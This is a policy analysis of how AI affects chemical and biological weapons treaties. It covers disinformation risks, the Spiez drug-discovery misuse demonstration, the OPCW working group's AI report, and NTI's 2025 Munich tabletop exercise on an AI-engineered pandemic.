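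False information would have even more time to spread after a suspected biological attack. Even a natural outbreak can frighten people, and a false claim that a laboratory created it takes far longer to refute than to make. Each side could settle on its own version of events while the UN Secretary-General assembled a team from the roster.

The team's findings might not end the dispute. The accused government could point to the exposed forgeries, including ones the investigators never used, and say the whole case was fabricated. How much this helps depends on the voting rules. A single government could use the claim to block a decision in BWC meetings, which require consensus, and a single permanent member could do the same in the Security Council with its veto. CWC members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, as they did in 2021 when they suspended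 some of Syria's rights. Disinformation would have to sway more than a third of those voting to block such a decision.

Disputed accusations of weapons use can arise without deepfakes or any other AI. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that its allies were using against villagers in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees described a "yellow rain", and some laboratory tests appeared to find the toxins. Meselson, who later co-founded the Harvard Sussex Program, and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen in bee droppings, so the accusation could have been an honest mistake. UN investigators reached no firm conclusion, and the US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

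The case supports Ghionis and colleagues' view that AI mostly worsens old problems. It also shows how badly institutions handled one of these problems when the only evidence was some leaves, some blood samples and a limited number of interviews. AI makes it easier to add false evidence, and it lets a guilty government dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes.

Sundaram raises a slower danger, that people might use AI to shape stories about whether biological weapons are useful or necessary, and so weaken the norm against them. This would be harder to turn into an exercise because participants would have no single event to respond to. A scenario might instead follow several years of false accusations, ending with a government telling its public that everyone else has these weapons and it needs them too.

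Campaigners have raised disinformation under both treaties. In CWCC's *NGO Statement on State Disinformation* (2025), addressed to the 2024 conference of CWC members, a coalition of non-governmental organisations asks the OPCW to deal with disinformation more comprehensively. An international initiative against disinformation about weapons of mass destruction held an event alongside a BWC meeting, attended by about 40 people, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Ray Gough at Biological Weapons Convention Side-Event*.

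### Are the existing rules enough?

Moon and Ghionis suggest that the task may be less to create new rules than to actively maintain the existing ones. Whether they are right depends on the worry in question, and on whether "rules" means only the prohibition or also the means of detecting violations.

| Worry | Rule that applies | Who could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses a chatbot to plan an attack | Both treaties require states to ban this at home | Police, and perhaps the AI company |
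| A state designs a toxic chemical that no schedule lists | The CWC's general purpose criterion | The OPCW, usually after a request or an attack |
| A state hides a biological weapons project in ordinary research | The BWC's general purpose criterion | Other states' intelligence services; the treaty has no inspectors |
| A state fabricates evidence of an attack | No direct ban in either treaty | The OPCW or a UN team, if somebody sends one |

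The claim is strongest on the prohibition of weapons. A new ban on AI-designed chemical weapons would add nothing, and might imply that they had been legal. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper for a biosecurity competition, argues that new technology is outpacing the BWC's definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum", but for new agents, at least, the vacuum has more to do with enforcement than with the definition.

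*Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) shows how little a broad ban can achieve by itself, using the example of toxins and bioregulators (natural substances that control processes in the body). The drafters meant both treaties to be comprehensive and to keep up with new technology, but the paper argues that a regulatory gap could leave both unable to prevent weapons based on these substances. Both treaties ban toxin weapons, yet toxins get very little checking, as was already the case before there were AI tools for designing such molecules.

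Fabricated evidence is the hardest case for Moon and Ghionis's suggestion, because neither treaty forbids a government from publishing a false accusation. The closest provision is in the CWC, which lets the Executive Council consider making a state pay some of the cost of a challenge inspection if it abused its right to request one. That provision doesn't apply to a government that releases a forged video without requesting an inspection.

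"Amend and augment" also means different things for the two treaties. The OPCW's members can add training in detecting forgeries or ask its laboratories to prepare for a wider range of chemicals. The BWC has no comparable body to improve. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* calls norms such as the BWC "not well-suited" to the challenges that AI presents, though the ban itself seems suited to them well enough. The biological side lacks investigators to send. Governments could partly meet that need through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, without changing the BWC, by nominating more experts and laboratories, paying for their training and letting them practise on cases that include false evidence.

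## How has the chemical weapons regime explored AI, from a thought experiment to an expert report?

The Sussex researchers collected people's worries about AI and built scenarios from them. The best-known exercise on AI and chemical weapons started when a Swiss government laboratory asked a small American drug company how somebody could misuse its software.

Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference called Spiez Convergence every two years. Scientists and disarmament experts meet there to look for developments in chemistry, biology and related technologies that could affect the CWC or the BWC. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for new medicines, to the 2021 conference.

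### A thought experiment that ran on a computer

Thought experiments about weapons usually can't be tested safely, but the company's scientists could take theirs one step further without handling any chemicals, by using their drug-discovery software to look for harmful molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports the result. Two of the four authors worked for the company, one was an academic who studies biological threats, and one was from Spiez Laboratory. The company's scientists wrote that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation.

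In less than six hours, the software proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents. The paper's summary describes a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The experiment showed that commercial software built to find medicines could also propose poisons.

But the toxicity was only a prediction. Such software estimates a molecule's toxicity from measurements of other chemicals, and some of the estimates will be wrong. The company made none of the molecules, so the demonstration gives no evidence that anybody could make a particular one, that it would be stable enough to store, or that it would work as a weapon. A list of molecules also does not remove the traditional obstacles to producing such chemicals illicitly. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which an expert group later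 reviewed the demonstration, lists these as the need for long practical experience, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains.

The length of the list is also a poor measure of the danger. A government that wants a lethal chemical can already choose from many known ones, so thousands of untested candidates would add little. The candidates matter more for the CWC's schedules, which are very unlikely to list a newly proposed molecule.

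The expert group concluded that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous chemistry. That may well be true, but the demonstration is weak evidence for it, because professional drug designers carried it out with their own software. It is much better evidence that people who work with these tools every day can overlook how they could be misused, since these designers had not considered the question until a conference organiser asked. The Spiez invitation was very successful as an exploratory exercise because it led them to consider misuse.

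### From Rabat to a working group

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board was interested in AI before the paper appeared. In 2012 it noted the growth of shared chemical databases, and in 2018 it recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI and related fields. The Board followed up with a two-day workshop in June 2022, three months after Urbina and colleagues published. In 2023 it advised the OPCW to study the opportunities in AI-assisted chemistry as well as the risks.

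In its early discussions of AI, the Secretariat looked for ways the technology could benefit the organisation's own work, according to the OPCW (2025). In April 2024 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, invited ten outside experts to The Hague. AiXist (2025), a consortium concerned with existential risks from AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations involved. The Board then recommended a temporary working group on AI, and the OPCW (2024) published the Director-General's agreement that July.

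In October 2024, before the group started work, Morocco and the OPCW held a three-day global conference on AI in Rabat. It drew 190 participants from governments, international bodies, universities, campaign groups and the chemical industry, representing 46 states parties. According to the Moroccan news agency MAP, Morocco's foreign minister told the opening session that one aim was to find ways to strengthen key provisions of the treaty. The conference also stressed that every region should be able to benefit from AI, and that AI could help developing countries carry out their duties under the CWC. Members of the BWC have a similar argument about access to technology under Article X. In Rabat, the issue came up before the OPCW had bought or built much AI technology.

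The OPCW also set up an AI Research Challenge, with money from the European Union and Britain. According to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*, its purpose was to find uses of AI that would strengthen the organisation's capabilities and its readiness for future challenges. The projects concern how well AI can predict the properties of chemicals and help forensic laboratories. Unlike an exercise such as the one at Spiez, which explores what could go wrong, a research contest explores what might work and has the advantage that other laboratories can check the results.

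The Temporary Working Group on AI began its one-year mandate in January 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 states parties and were drawn from the Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. After an informal online meeting that month, the group met in April in The Hague and in June in Shanghai, hosted by an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The third and last full meeting took place in September at the OPCW's chemistry centre, according to the OPCW (2025). Between meetings, the members talked online roughly every two weeks. They heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and three from Secretariat staff who explained what inspectors need and what limits their work.

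The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted a meeting. This probably helps the report, because none of them can easily dismiss it as a rival's project.

The group's instructions covered six technical areas, which it divided among four subgroups. One studied chemical synthesis planning and laboratory automation. Another considered the OPCW's data and how to protect it. A third looked at software that predicts the properties of chemicals or combines readings from several sensors, and the fourth studied simulation and training. The whole group had to reach consensus on the findings.

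### Synthesis planning and automated laboratories

The Spiez demonstration stopped at a list of molecules. The subgroup on synthesis asked about the next steps: working out how to make a molecule and then making it.

The subgroup found that AI planning tools can now help chemists find a route, choose ingredients and improve reaction conditions, which makes planning quicker and lowers the technical barrier to it. Someone must still get the materials and carry out the work. It also found that the companies behind these tools differ a great deal in what they ask of customers, and that some barely check who is using the software.

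AI could have a greater effect on the practical stage through automated laboratories. The report distinguishes cloud laboratories, which carry out a remote client's instructions, from self-driving laboratories, where software also chooses the experiments. RAND researchers had identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations by April 2025. Self-driving laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research, but the report describes a move from custom-built systems towards standard, modular equipment.

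Export officials and police watching for weapons programmes have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. The client of an automated cloud laboratory may buy neither, so purchase records would show only part of the work. But the client depends on a company, which can ask who the client is, refuse the job and record what its machines did. The group therefore wants more attention to access checks and records at such companies. Whether an automated laboratory makes secret work easier or harder depends largely on how its owner runs it, and on whether any government requires the owner to be careful.

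This part of the report relies mostly on published reviews and expert presentations. The group writes that AI "may" or "could" change the risk, but for synthesis and automation it does not estimate how likely the change is or how soon it might come. It also cites a review that found the long-term path of self-driving laboratories hard to predict because cost, patents and safety rules all affect it. A planner could use the findings to decide where to look, but would need more information to decide how much money to spend on the problem.

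### Declarations, detection and inspector training

The other subgroups mainly examined how the OPCW could use AI in its own work. Their findings are less dramatic but better supported, because the Secretariat knows its own working conditions.

The clearest example is the handling of declarations, which roughly 90 states parties submit in six languages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff have to type in the data. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The OPCW has collected this material since 1997 but cannot easily search it, so staff struggle to spot trends or contradictions.

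The group looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and handles similar paperwork. The IAEA has begun to use LLMs and other AI tools to process reports on a computer system with no outside connection. The OPCW's version would have three steps. Software would first turn each declaration into machine-readable text, translating it if necessary. It would then extract the relevant figures and put them into a common format. Finally, a staff member would check and approve the record before it went into a secure database.

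The software would have to leave every declaration as the state submitted it, including any mistakes. If a program silently corrected what looked like a typing error, it might erase the only sign of a false declaration, and the state could fairly complain that somebody had altered its official statement. The group also wants the OPCW to tell states parties how it uses AI, and to try the system on a small batch of declarations before using it more widely.

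Such a database would help with what the OPCW calls transfer discrepancies. For example, one country might declare that it exported 40 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to a neighbour, while the neighbour declares importing 25. The explanation may be innocent, such as a shipment that crossed the border in January, but somebody should ask. At present a person has to find the two figures in separate documents, perhaps in different languages.

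Better software can only compare what states have declared, though. It could flag an unusual change in a country's yearly figures, but it would not find a chemical that the schedules omit or a stockpile that a government does not declare.

The subgroup on prediction addressed some of the chemicals missing from the lists. A laboratory usually identifies a substance by measuring its spectrum and comparing it with a library of known spectra. This works well for familiar industrial chemicals, but a new substance has no entry in the library, and little information is publicly available even on the nerve agents that states added to Schedule 1 in 2020. AI models can predict the spectrum of an unmeasured chemical, and laboratories could add these predictions to their libraries. Predicted properties could also help inspectors choose protective equipment.

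A prediction may be accurate enough to guide a search but not to support an accusation. The group therefore wants the OPCW's designated laboratories to test the models against reference standards, and it warns that an adversary could try to deceive AI-based detectors. If a finding on alleged use depended on a predicted fingerprint, the accused state would question the model's error rate.

The subgroup on training proposed simulated inspections in which staff wear headsets or work with real detectors in an artificial setting. Older simulators follow a fixed script, so trainees who repeat an exercise know what to expect. AI could change events in response to the trainee's actions, while an instructor watches and can step in. The European Union has already funded a broadly similar virtual-reality system, VERTIgO, which Italy's military school for nuclear, biological and chemical defence uses.

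The same subgroup suggested that AI could improve tabletop exercises. An organiser could, for instance, add a simulated social media feed on which false stories about a chemical incident spread while the players are still trying to establish the facts. This would suit the invented border-town case, because the players would have to decide when to correct a rumour and when to wait for laboratory results. It would also make sessions harder to compare, since each group might see different posts.

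### Sixteen recommendations

The report makes 16 recommendations in five areas.

| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Follow AI in general and automated laboratories in particular; hold targeted exercises |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Talk to software companies and journals; draw up indicators of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Process declarations with AI; test AI models for identifying chemicals |
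| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors with simulations; study possible new threats |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train officials in states parties; pair countries that have more and less AI experience |

Half of them fall under verification and readiness, and these mostly concern the OPCW's own software, staff and skills. The balance reflects what the organisation can control, since, as the group points out, it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can hire a data scientist if its members approve the money, but it cannot order a software company to check its customers, only make the company aware of the treaty and encourage it to be careful.

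The group proposes targeted exercises as part of monitoring automated laboratories. It wants the OPCW to use them to explore real-world cases, alongside technical assessments and talks with developers, but doesn't specify their form. One possibility is a tabletop exercise for Secretariat staff, national officials and a laboratory company. The company receives an order that makes an employee uneasy, and the players work out whom the employee should call, whether that office has the power to act, and what the company may legally disclose about a client. No player would need to understand the chemistry. The exercise could reveal that the company and the officials each expected the other to raise the alarm, a gap that a technical review could easily miss.

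Indicators of misuse are warning signs that would help national authorities recognise when somebody is using AI in a way that undermines the treaty. The group counts accidents and ignorance as misuse, as well as malice. It argues that the signs may increasingly appear in digital records and not only in physical activity, and it suggests workshops where experts from states parties would develop the list of indicators and keep it up to date.

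Such signs would be hard to use on their own. Suppose a million people use chemical design software and ten of them want to make a weapon. If a warning sign flags nine of the ten, but also one in every hundred honest users, it would flag about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom would want to make a weapon. Chemists who work on pesticides, antidotes or industrial safety routinely study toxic molecules, so an authority would also need to know who the user was and what the work was for. The company is more likely than the authority to have that information. A list of indicators would therefore be of limited use unless companies had a reason and a lawful way to report what they saw.

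One recommendation comes close to repeating the Spiez demonstration for defensive purposes. The group wants the Secretariat to explore AI tools to map chemicals related to known warfare agents and identify possible gaps in the schedules. This could shorten delays like the one that followed the Salisbury attack. The results would also be valuable to a weapons programme, so the OPCW would have to decide how much to share with its 193 members, some of whom accuse one another of breaking the treaty.

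Capacity building responds to the concern about access raised in Rabat. The Secretariat would pair states that have advanced AI skills with states still developing them, for training and exchange of experience. Pairing alone would not prevent the split between regions that Ghionis and Lele feared, but a government is more likely to trust an AI-assisted check of its declarations if some of its officials understand how the check works.

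### What the group left out

The group writes that it concentrated on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and its members, "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This focus matched its instructions, which covered the current state of the art and the progress expected in the near term.

This choice has advantages. Governments do not have to agree about the distant future to accept that typing in handwritten declarations wastes inspectors' time. Members from 14 countries could agree on what a planning tool does, whereas a scenario about a government that cheats would have started an argument about which government the author meant. The recommendations are also specific enough for the Secretariat to start work on them, which is rarely true of what scenario workshops produce.

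The drawback is that the six technical areas have no obvious place for motives, accusations or the behaviour of states. When Ghionis urged the CWC's members to take that wider view in November 2025, the group had nearly finished its work. The group does propose including false information in training exercises. But a review organised by type of technology will tend to treat false information as a feature of a simulator, when it may be a guilty government's main use of AI.

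A technical review also cannot show how one party's decision changes another's. Suppose a cloud laboratory in one country carries out work for a client in a second, and somebody uses the product as a weapon in a third. The report's findings explain how this could happen without the client handling a chemical, but not what the Executive Council would do if the laboratory's government refused to hand over the company's records, or if the client's government said criminals had stolen the account. Diplomats playing the governments would at least learn which rules each side relied on and where they disagreed about them.

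Another drawback of consensus is that readers cannot tell which findings divided the members. If the group had also used a Delphi study, it could have published the range of opinion on questions such as how soon automated laboratories will matter for the treaty. If half the experts had said three years and half fifteen, the result would have been awkward to present but very useful to a budget committee.

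In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from April 2026, Peter Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, call the analysis "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the states parties. The description is fair for the technical findings. Deciding that a possibility is too speculative to examine is harder to call neutral, because that judgment depends partly on how fast someone expects AI to progress.

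The Spiez case suggests that how soon something might become possible is not the best test of whether to study it. The software and people who could run it already existed in 2021, so the demonstration required an unusual question about existing technology rather than a prediction about future technology. A group restricted to near-term developments could ask such questions just as well, but it would have to set aside time for ones that no published review has answered, because a reviewer of the literature in 2021 would not have found the demonstration there.

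### Since the report appeared

Governments welcomed the project before seeing its result. In *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the November conference, South Korea described AI as both a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification and a possible source of new risks, and said it looked forward to the group's recommendations.

CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and lists an OPCW press release of 11 March that called it a landmark. In a statement to the Executive Council on 10 March, Arias presented the report as "a relevant document" and a basis for further discussion. He said that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it formally, and that he would endorse it after that. The Secretariat had already put it online so that states parties could start to consider it.

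The Board scheduled its next session for 5 to 8 May 2026. As of December 2026, there is no public record that it adopted the report or that the Director-General endorsed it, and few governments seem to have responded to the recommendations in detail. The delay does not necessarily mean that anyone objects. But some of the recommendations need new staff or equipment, and the states parties approve the OPCW's budget, so support for the recommendations would not be enough without funding.

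The states parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working, and the Sixth Review Conference is due in 2028. The Board sent a report on science and technology to each of the last three review conferences. Its report for the Fifth came out in February 2023, about three months before the meeting. If the Board keeps to that pattern, its advice will be due in early 2028, more than two years after the working group's mandate ended. The group concluded that AI is changing too quickly for any single assessment with a fixed end date to be enough. Its request for continued monitoring is therefore probably the most urgent of the 16 recommendations, since without monitoring, delegates in 2028 would be relying on an account of AI as it stood in 2025.

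## What happened when senior leaders faced a fictional AI-engineered pandemic?

A few weeks after the OPCW's AI group started work, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders, officials and security experts. NTI is a non-profit organisation in Washington that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Its exercise opened with an attack that had already succeeded, whereas the OPCW group studied tools and mostly left aside the people who might misuse them. NTI (2025) had announced the exercise as an official side event for 13 February.

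*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants and two co-chairs. The co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who was NTI's chief executive at the time, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador from the conference's foundation. The participants had backgrounds in AI, biotechnology, public health and international security. They included a Harvard professor of government, the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, the chair of an international vaccine fund, a terrorism specialist from a Washington think tank, a scholar from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the founder of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, an American company that makes DNA to order, and one was NTI's president at the time. The list includes no serving BWC diplomat and nobody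 from the laboratories best known for building biological design tools.

### The fifth in a series

NTI had already run four exercises with the conference, all about pandemics that people had caused. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, in which 18 leaders discussed an outbreak in a country with an insurgency. The second took place in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. In *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Cameron, Yassif and colleagues (2020) stress that they designed it before anybody knew of the virus. The third, which Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac describe in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, featured an unusual strain of monkeypox. When a real monkeypox outbreak began in 2022 at roughly the date in the story, social media users noticed the match and NTI posted an explanation.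 The fourth, according to NTI, had 22 participants and a scenario in which 120 million people died.

| Year | Fictional cause | What the organisers mainly asked for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Terrorists, perhaps with a state behind them | A permanent UN coordinator and a stronger UN investigation team |
| 2020 | A leak from a state's secret weapons laboratory | A body to reduce the risks of biotechnology, more openness between states, and a way to establish how an outbreak began |
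| 2021 | A terrorist attack | A global alert system, a preparedness fund, and the body and origin investigations proposed in 2020 |
| 2022 | One state's attack on another's livestock | Origin investigations again, a UN response unit and better intelligence |
| 2025 | Extremists using AI | Research on safeguards for AI tools, national AI institutes, an international forum and AI for defence against disease |

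The organisers' requests followed the exercise scenarios fairly closely. They asked for better investigations after exercises about confused investigations, and for safeguards on AI tools after an exercise about those tools.

### Three moves

The 2025 scenario begins in the fictional country of Ankovia, where doctors in several cities see the same unusual illness at once. Scientists soon suspect that someone engineered the virus. By the second move, investigators have traced the attack to KILL-9, an Ankovian extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up, and found that it used biological design tools. The group has money, trained microbiologists and virologists, and a remote, well-stocked compound where it expects to wait out the catastrophe. The third move takes place a year later, as a vaccine finally starts to reach people around the world.

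| Move | Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | about 857 million | about 60 million | 7.0 |

Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of the consultancy Deloitte built the epidemic model behind these numbers. In the model, the death rate depends on the supply of ventilators, and the virus itself doesn't become deadlier between the moves. Out of 1,000 infected people, 100 need a ventilator, and anyone who needs one but doesn't get it dies. The model assumes that 10 of the 100 die untreated even when machines are available, because they never reach a hospital or the machines are in the wrong place. Of the 90 who get a ventilator, 5 per cent die anyway, which brings the total to 14 or 15 deaths, or about 1.5 per cent of those infected. With no ventilators,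 all 100 would die, or 10 per cent. The rate at the third move, 7 per cent, is between the two because the machines have run out in many places and some of the infected have not yet recovered or died.

The model gives the world about 658,000 ventilators, and each patient needs one for 28 days. Running without a break for 400 days, the machines could treat about 9.4 million people, but roughly 86 million of those infected by the third move would eventually need one. The modellers took the speed of spread and the incubation period from published studies of real outbreaks, but the figure of one in ten infected people needing a ventilator was an assumption made for the scenario. Halving it would roughly halve the deaths, so the 60 million deaths reflect how severe the organisers wanted the event to be and are not a prediction for a real pandemic.

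The scenario is less generous about AI's benefits. In the story, AI speeds up vaccine development, yet vaccination starts on day 400 of the model. Countries began vaccinating against COVID-19 sooner, about a year after the first reported cases. The model then allows four million doses a day. The world gave more than 13 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines in little over two years, an average of well above ten million a day, but Severance and colleagues describe four million as close to the peak rate. The mistake doesn't affect the 60 million deaths, since the story stops as vaccination begins, but it makes the outlook after the third move much bleaker than it needed to be.

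NTI had prepared the story in advance, including fictional news videos, so the participants could not change its course. In the first two moves they discussed the virus, the design tools and the lack of safeguards on those tools. In the third they acted as an International Commission of Inquiry to recommend ways to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. The exercise was much closer to an expert panel discussing a prepared scenario than to a game in which players' decisions affect what happens next.

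### Six findings

Severance and colleagues attribute six findings to the participants' discussion:

1. The scenario is plausible, and worrying enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and could also make the worst ones worse.
3. Existing security arrangements are not equipped for such threats, but there are many points at which somebody could intervene.
4. The people who build AI tools for biology can lead in making them safer.
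5. Governments and experts need an official international forum on these risks.
6. Safeguards should not hold back useful science more than necessary.

The authors chose the wording, and one of them, the consultant Kevin O'Prey, has facilitated the series. They attribute many views to "several participants" or "one participant" and publish no votes, so readers can't tell whether a majority view had eight supporters or thirteen. No participant, however, favoured waiting to see what happens. That is unsurprising after a session about 60 million deaths, but the group included people with very different jobs and from rival countries.

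The participants compared KILL-9 with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, and with an al-Qaeda project in Afghanistan. Such groups failed mostly because they lacked scientific skill or because the authorities caught them in time. The participants thought that AI, and chatbots in particular, might help a future group make up for a lack of skill. The worry is reasonable, but KILL-9 is an odd example of it because the scenario gives the group trained virologists from the start. Several participants assumed that such an attack is unlikely but considered it serious because of the damage it would do. Settling whether AI tools could do what the scenario requires would take evidence about the tools, which a discussion among 14 people could not provide.

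### Where the participants disagreed

The second finding leaves out a disagreement among participants about what AI can't do. Several expected chatbots, design tools and automated laboratories to merge, so that a user could state a goal in ordinary language and leave most of the work to software and robots. Others replied that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment, and that AI has little effect on this. They also doubted that instructions can replace hands-on laboratory skill.

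Participants broadly agreed that at the time of the exercise only technically sophisticated groups could make something like the fictional virus, even with AI's help. They disagreed about how quickly that would change, so the two sides may have been talking about different years. The disagreement matters for policy because someone who believes materials and skill will remain hard to get will want to watch suppliers and laboratories, while someone who expects automation to supply the skill will worry more about who can use the software.

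Participants also disagreed about how much AI would help states. One argued that a government with a weapons programme already has experts and so needs AI less. Others answered that AI would still make such a programme more effective, and that nobody could stop a government from using it, except perhaps by influencing what the government wants. One participant suggested that AI helps terrorists most with attacking and governments most with defending, because governments can use it to spot outbreaks and develop vaccines. If that is right, controls on tools should concentrate on small groups. But this assumes that governments will build the defences, and participants at previous exercises in the series repeatedly complained that governments had not.

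### How the commission rated the options

In the third move, the participants considered six courses of action. They asked whether each would work, whether anybody could carry it out, and how much it would hinder useful research. They could recommend adopting it, rejecting it or looking into it further.

| Option | Would it work? | Is it feasible? | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderately to highly effective | Yes | Low, if done properly |
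| Incentives, such as grant conditions | Yes, especially within one country | Easier for national governments | Low |
| Built-in screening of a tool's outputs | Medium to high | Medium; the technology is immature | No rating reported |
| Norms, such as codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Easy | No rating reported |
| Penalties | Sharply disputed | Doubtful between countries | No rating reported |
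| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | High |

Managed access, which involves checking users, came out best. In the version Severance and colleagues describe, a low-risk tool might require simple registration, and a high-risk one would require proof of the user's employer, qualifications and project. Several participants insisted that researchers in every region must have a fair chance of passing the checks. They also wanted scientists to help write the rules, because academics are used to sharing tools openly and would otherwise distrust the system. Keeping what scientists like about open tools, such as easy access and somebody to maintain them, while still checking users may partly address this.

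KILL-9 would have been a hard case for managed access. It had real scientists and looked like a company, so it might have passed a check on employers and qualifications. A check on the project would have been more likely to expose it, as would records of what the group did with the tool. The published ratings don't show how participants thought managed access, their favourite option, would have dealt with KILL-9. Asking them would have been easy, and would have tested managed access better than a general rating did.

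The participants supported incentives partly because governments control research money, so a funding agency can refuse to pay a laboratory that ignores biosecurity rules. They were less sure about screening, in which the tool checks its own designs and withholds or flags dangerous ones. One participant said current screening tools "aren't very good." Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) later came to a similar conclusion in *Know Your Scientist*, that checking users suits biology better than inspecting outputs.

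Codes of conduct were easy to recommend, but they seemed unlikely to stop an apocalyptic extremist, who probably wouldn't sign one. Some participants said the codes might be "security theater", meaning that they look like protection without providing much. They may still keep honest researchers from releasing a risky tool without thinking about it. Participants disagreed most about penalties. Some thought penalties would deter people, while others doubted that countries would ever agree on how to enforce them.

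Controls on training data got the least support, and most participants wanted to reject them or explore them only in very limited cases. They objected mainly that the data are already public and that restricting them would hurt medical research. But Severance and colleagues define the option as covering only data that are not yet public or not yet produced, and they acknowledge that the group said little about such data. The low rating is therefore weak evidence against the option itself, though it is good evidence against restricting existing databases, which the option did not propose. The idea still has supporters, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a later article in *Science* on governing biological data alongside NTI's own work on managed access.

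NTI had chosen the list of options before the exercise. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), an NTI paper published three months earlier, discussed managed access, built-in screening and limits on training data. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper doubted that leaving dangerous organisms out of a model's training data would work, because the model might be able to fill in the gaps. The Munich group therefore gave a second opinion on NTI's options and was not asked to propose its own. NTI later developed the winning option in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026).

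### Four recommendations from the authors

Severance and colleagues write that their recommendations do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. They ask governments, companies and charitable funders to pay for research on safeguards for AI tools in biology, both technical measures and policies such as incentives. They also want governments of countries with an AI industry to set up AI safety and security institutes whose work includes biology. The institutes would test the safeguards that companies propose, which might spare the companies stricter regulation.

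The third recommendation is an international platform where developers, scientists and officials can agree on good practice. The last is to use AI for defence, for example to detect outbreaks, design vaccines and notice suspicious patterns in purchases or payments.

NTI supported most of these recommendations before the exercise. Its 2023 report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, had called for an international forum, a research agenda on safeguards, and AI tools against pandemics. NTI then founded the forum and says more than 25 experts and officials attended its first meeting, held online in April 2024. Severance and colleagues recommend a global platform, give this forum as an example, and ask governments to support it. Only the call for national institutes is clearly newer, and it builds on promises that ten countries and the European Union made at a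 2024 summit in Seoul.

Some of the participants also had close ties to the sponsor. Elizabeth Cameron, one of the 14, had been an NTI vice president and led the reports on the 2019 and 2020 exercises. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience had been interviewed for NTI's 2023 report. Cameron, Diggans and Brian Tse of Concordia AI later signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), as did three of the four people who wrote the exercise report. Cameron, Diggans and Tse also joined the panel for NTI's *Report Launch*.

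None of this is improper, since few people know both AI and biosecurity, and they tend to meet one another. But some members of the group had helped to create a forum of the kind they agreed the world needs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from outsiders. The praise for DNA companies' voluntary customer checks as a model for AI developers is also weaker evidence, because two of the 14 people in the room worked for a DNA company. The ratings are more informative, because participants were less enthusiastic about several options than a sponsor might have hoped.

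### Did the exercise test the Biological Weapons Convention?

The participants concluded that the BWC lacks the technical expertise and flexibility to deal with fast-moving AI threats. They said much the same about the World Health Organization and a UN Security Council resolution that obliges every state to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The co-chairs repeat the criticism of the BWC in their foreword.

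The participants' opinion of the BWC is probably correct. A treaty with no inspectors and a handful of staff can't keep track of new software. But the exercise provides very little evidence for this opinion, because nobody in the story tries to use the treaty. Ankovia doesn't ask for help under Article VII, and no government takes a complaint to the Security Council. Working out who was responsible would cause the most trouble in a real case, but it is settled within four weeks of story time. The participants never saw the BWC fail, so they must have held this opinion before they came to Munich.

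The choice of attacker also matters because the BWC binds governments, and it reaches a group like KILL-9 only through the laws that each government must pass and enforce at home. By the time the exercise starts, that safeguard has failed in Ankovia, but how it failed isn't in the published story. Ankovia may have had no law, it may have had a law but no officials to enforce it, or a convincing start-up may have fooled the officials. Each failure would need a different remedy, and only some of them involve AI.

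KILL-9 also has everything it needs except a design, and the story gives it AI tools to make one. An exercise built this way can't show how much difference AI made. NTI could have tested this by giving a second group the same story without the AI tools and comparing the answers. If both groups had found the BWC unequipped, the treaty's weakness would not be specific to AI.

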